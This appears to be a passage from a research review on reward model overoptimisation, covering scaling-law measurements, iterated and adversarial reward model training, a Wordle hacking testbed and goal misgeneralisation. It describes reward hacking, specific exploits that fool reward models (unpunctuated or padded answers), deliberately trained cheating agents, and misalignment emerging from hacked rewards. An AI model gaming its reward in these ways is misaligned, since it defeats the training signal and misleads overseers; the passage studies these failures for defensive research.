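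ArtifactReward is a general vision-language model. A program tuned its instructions using about 200 images, some with artefacts and some without. Adding it to the human-preference scorer raised realism on one benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. So a few examples that targeted a specific weakness in the scorer achieved more than adding a second general-purpose scorer. However, the model had presumably learned what a deformed hand looks like in its earlier training, so the examples did not have to teach it that.

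A scorer can also keep changing as the generator trains. In *AdvFD*, Gao and colleagues start from a generator that minimises a Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of features that frozen networks extract from real and generated images. They first showed that adding a single noise pattern to every image improved one such distance from 3.31 to 2.56 (lower is better), even though it left visible artefacts. Over 25,000 training steps, the distance they optimised, which used one network's features, improved by 29.4%, while the distance measured with another network's features worsened by 8.5%.

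Their remedy is to add a network that keeps learning to distinguish the current generated images from real ones. On one generator, this lowered two combined distance measures by 41.4% and 38.0%. They argue that adding more frozen networks would not be enough, because a fixed set can miss new flaws.

Updating a reward model adversarially resembles retraining a forward model on the states that the planner visits. As in a simulator, nobody has to label the data, because the program already records which images are real. But the reward model learns only what real images look like, which is not the same as what people want. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) takes this approach. It reports win rates of up to 70% for image quality and 85.3% for aesthetics, depending on the underlying reward, but still finds some of that reward's bias in the results.

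### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements for language models. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels, then optimised a language model against the small models while tracking the gold score.

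They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the tuned model's answers become less typical of the original model. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first curve is for a search that samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

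In an invented example of the search with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$ and falls back to 0 at $d=4$. The divergence of this search is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the score peaks when the search picks the best of about 150 answers and returns to 0 when it picks the best of about 24 million.

The two coefficients roughly match two mechanisms that also affect forward models. Random error in the reward model causes the chosen answer to be overrated, which lowers $\alpha$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the noise is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the gold score still rises with the predicted score, only more slowly, so such noise can't explain a decline. They attribute most of $\beta$ to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where, for example, a rule that longer answers are better may stop holding. Training coverage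 should therefore mainly affect $\beta$.

More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times instead of once made no difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not find a clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In their setting, a penalty on the KL divergence acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance.

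Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that tune a language model directly on comparisons.

### More comparisons of the same kind

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The two curves were clearly distinguishable only for the larger reward models.

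If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%. (The fitted curves also have a constant term, so the measured increase can differ.)

The theory behind the curve is a coverage argument. Imagine a pool of possible answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and about every other answer the data contain no information. Choosing one of those gains nothing on average, so the most a system can hope for is the best of roughly $2pM$ relevant answers that somebody compared. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, then

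$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The formula also implies that the optimisation budget $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Two assumptions limit what this implies about gaps in the data. First, the theory assumes that answers in the pool are unrelated, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between answers, much as the forward model in the game did between plans. Second, the theory's best policy treats an answer that nobody compared as average. A trained reward model may rate such an answer as excellent, which is how hacking begins. The bound therefore limits the benefit of data but gives little information about the damage a gap can do.

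The experiment doesn't test breadth separately either, because Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, so breadth and volume grew together. One language model produced all the training and test answers, and the optimiser could only choose among or reweight that model's answers.

Preference learning theory has a coverage condition like the one for offline reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the comparisons cover good behaviour. As with forward models, covering a good policy is enough only when the optimiser uses a pessimistic estimate.

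### Fresh and adversarial comparisons

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and tune again. This is Ross and Bagnell's scheme applied to rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their curve to predict its benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by

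$$\beta\,d\,\log k .$$

By this formula, the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The rounds do not reduce the noise behind $\alpha$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a language model of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation shrank with each round. In most versions the gains diminished after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version they tried.

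Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample of all of them. Part of the gain must come from having more data, since by the fourth round the pool held four times as many comparisons. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's model, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation even though better data could correct the reward model.

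*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for a method without a separate reward model. Training repeatedly on a fixed set of comparisons did worse than training on responses that the procedure improved between rounds. The newer responses were also better, so the test does not isolate the effect of using newer responses.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, went looking for the gaps on purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second language model to write answers that the target reward model $R_1$ rates above average and another reward model $R_2$ rates very low. It maximises

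$$R_1-\lambda R_2,$$

with $\lambda$ usually above 1. Successful attacks included answers without punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. In a test with a gold model, nearly every attack worked, while simply over-optimising a language model produced a comparable error on about 8% of prompts. The method also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer labeled as better and an attack labeled as worse. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. RLHF against the new reward model could run for three times as many steps before hacking appeared.

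No person labelled these pairs. The procedure assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it. This seems sound for extreme cases, since disagreement correlated at −0.70 with the gold score on the attacks. On ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05, so Bukharin and colleagues expect a general penalty for disagreement to add mostly noise. The search also can't find an exploit that both reward models score highly, because it needs the second model to give the answer a low score.

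In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Guerreiro (2026) corrects the reward model's outputs during training without changing the model itself. A language model periodically reads the latest answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In counselling and creative writing, optimising the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after Guerreiro retrained the reward model on comparisons aimed at the habits they had exposed, so this retraining did not fully replace monitoring the answers as optimisation continued.

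### What random data would mean for text

All of these methods select data to account for the optimiser's behaviour, with good reason, whereas the recordings in the game were random.

A simulator automatically gives the correct outcome of every random move, and one recorded step of the simulated ant provides 29 numbers describing its next state. Comparing two answers requires a judge and yields at most one bit. Programs can easily supply these judgements, as the gold models did, but the reward model then learns the program's preferences, including its mistakes.

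Random text would also be useless as coverage. Suppose a language model writes 100-token answers, choosing each token (a word fragment) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If about 100 tokens would be plausible at each point, the chance that a random sequence is plausible throughout is about 1 in $10^{270}$. A reward model trained on such sequences would learn little more than how to reject gibberish.

A forward model avoids this problem by chaining its predictions of single moves, but judging an answer is harder to split into separate steps. A single "not" near the end can make a good answer wrong, and whether a step in an argument is right may depend on what came ten sentences earlier.

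The game used choices among meaningful moves instead of random torques, and text allows something similar, because fluent answers can be paired with random questions. Bukharin and colleagues describe a method called RRM, which they found effective. It adds pairs that set a real answer to the prompt against a random answer to some other prompt. Labelling these pairs takes almost no effort, since an answer to a different question is almost always worse.

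Training a reward model on mismatched answers probably gives only limited protection. When mismatched answers were used as an attack, they never fooled the reward model, whereas the trained adversary almost always did. Training on them may make a reward model take the question into account, but an optimiser finds its exploits in other kinds of answers.

### Accurate estimates of the wrong reward

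Broader comparisons can help a reward model predict people's judgements more accurately, but they can't correct errors in the judgements themselves. Suppose raters score an answer by its accuracy plus half its confidence, although only accuracy matters. If all the training answers are confident exactly when they are accurate, the data don't determine how much each quality counts. Broader answers separate the two qualities, so the reward model learns to give confidence a weight of one half. It then predicts the raters' scores perfectly, but the optimiser can still increase the reward by making wrong answers sound confident.

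Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their study is that their gold model defines the truth, so the labels can't differ from what people really want. The same is true of the studies by Aouad and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues, and of the synthetic tests by Bukharin and colleagues. These results concern only the error that data can repair. In practice, that error occurs together with labels that don't match what people want, as in an example Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention, where a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball.

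Skalse and colleagues' theorem on order reversals does not distinguish between the two sources of error. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise, but note that their definition is conservative.

Coverage does not reliably reveal a wrong reward either. A small experiment, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested whether records of an honest Wordle player could expose a hacking one. The flawed reward gave too much credit for letters in the wrong position. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, and some produced better players instead, so the experimenter trained hackers to imitate a scripted cheat. The strongest hacker solved more games than its starting model (64.5% against 53.0%) but took longer, and its graded score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

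Every hacker tested had moved so far from the recorded play that the records were worthless for estimating its performance. But the best honest improver had also moved too far for a reliable estimate. This result comes from one training seed of one small model, but it agrees with the maze result, where the full-throttle Inverter was right to leave its data.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

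Varied training also reduces a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. Koch, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a platform game where the agent starts on the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far right. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

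Koch and colleagues then placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. The larger this share was, the less often the agents ignored the coin in the test.

The coin game result looks like the one in the ant game, but the coin game has no learned score to exploit. An agent that misses the coin gets a low reward by the same measure it trained on. The coin game and the cart controller both have ambiguous training data. The cart controller's recordings fit several forward models equally well, and levels with the coin always at the end fit both "get the coin" and "go right".

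Varied training data helps only if it separates the competing explanations. In another test, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, which appeared at random places in a maze. When offered a yellow star and a red gem, the agent nearly always went to the star. The gem's random placement had given it no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered. Bateman and colleagues' more recent results with forward models are consistent with this, since varied starting states helped the models more than random actions did.

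Later papers usually call this failure goal misgeneralisation, and newer evidence connects it with reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained on hackable rewards went on to misbehave in broader ways. An exploit learned from a faulty reward can thus affect behaviour in situations where that reward was never used. Varying the training tasks might not prevent this, because the same exploit could earn reward in every task.
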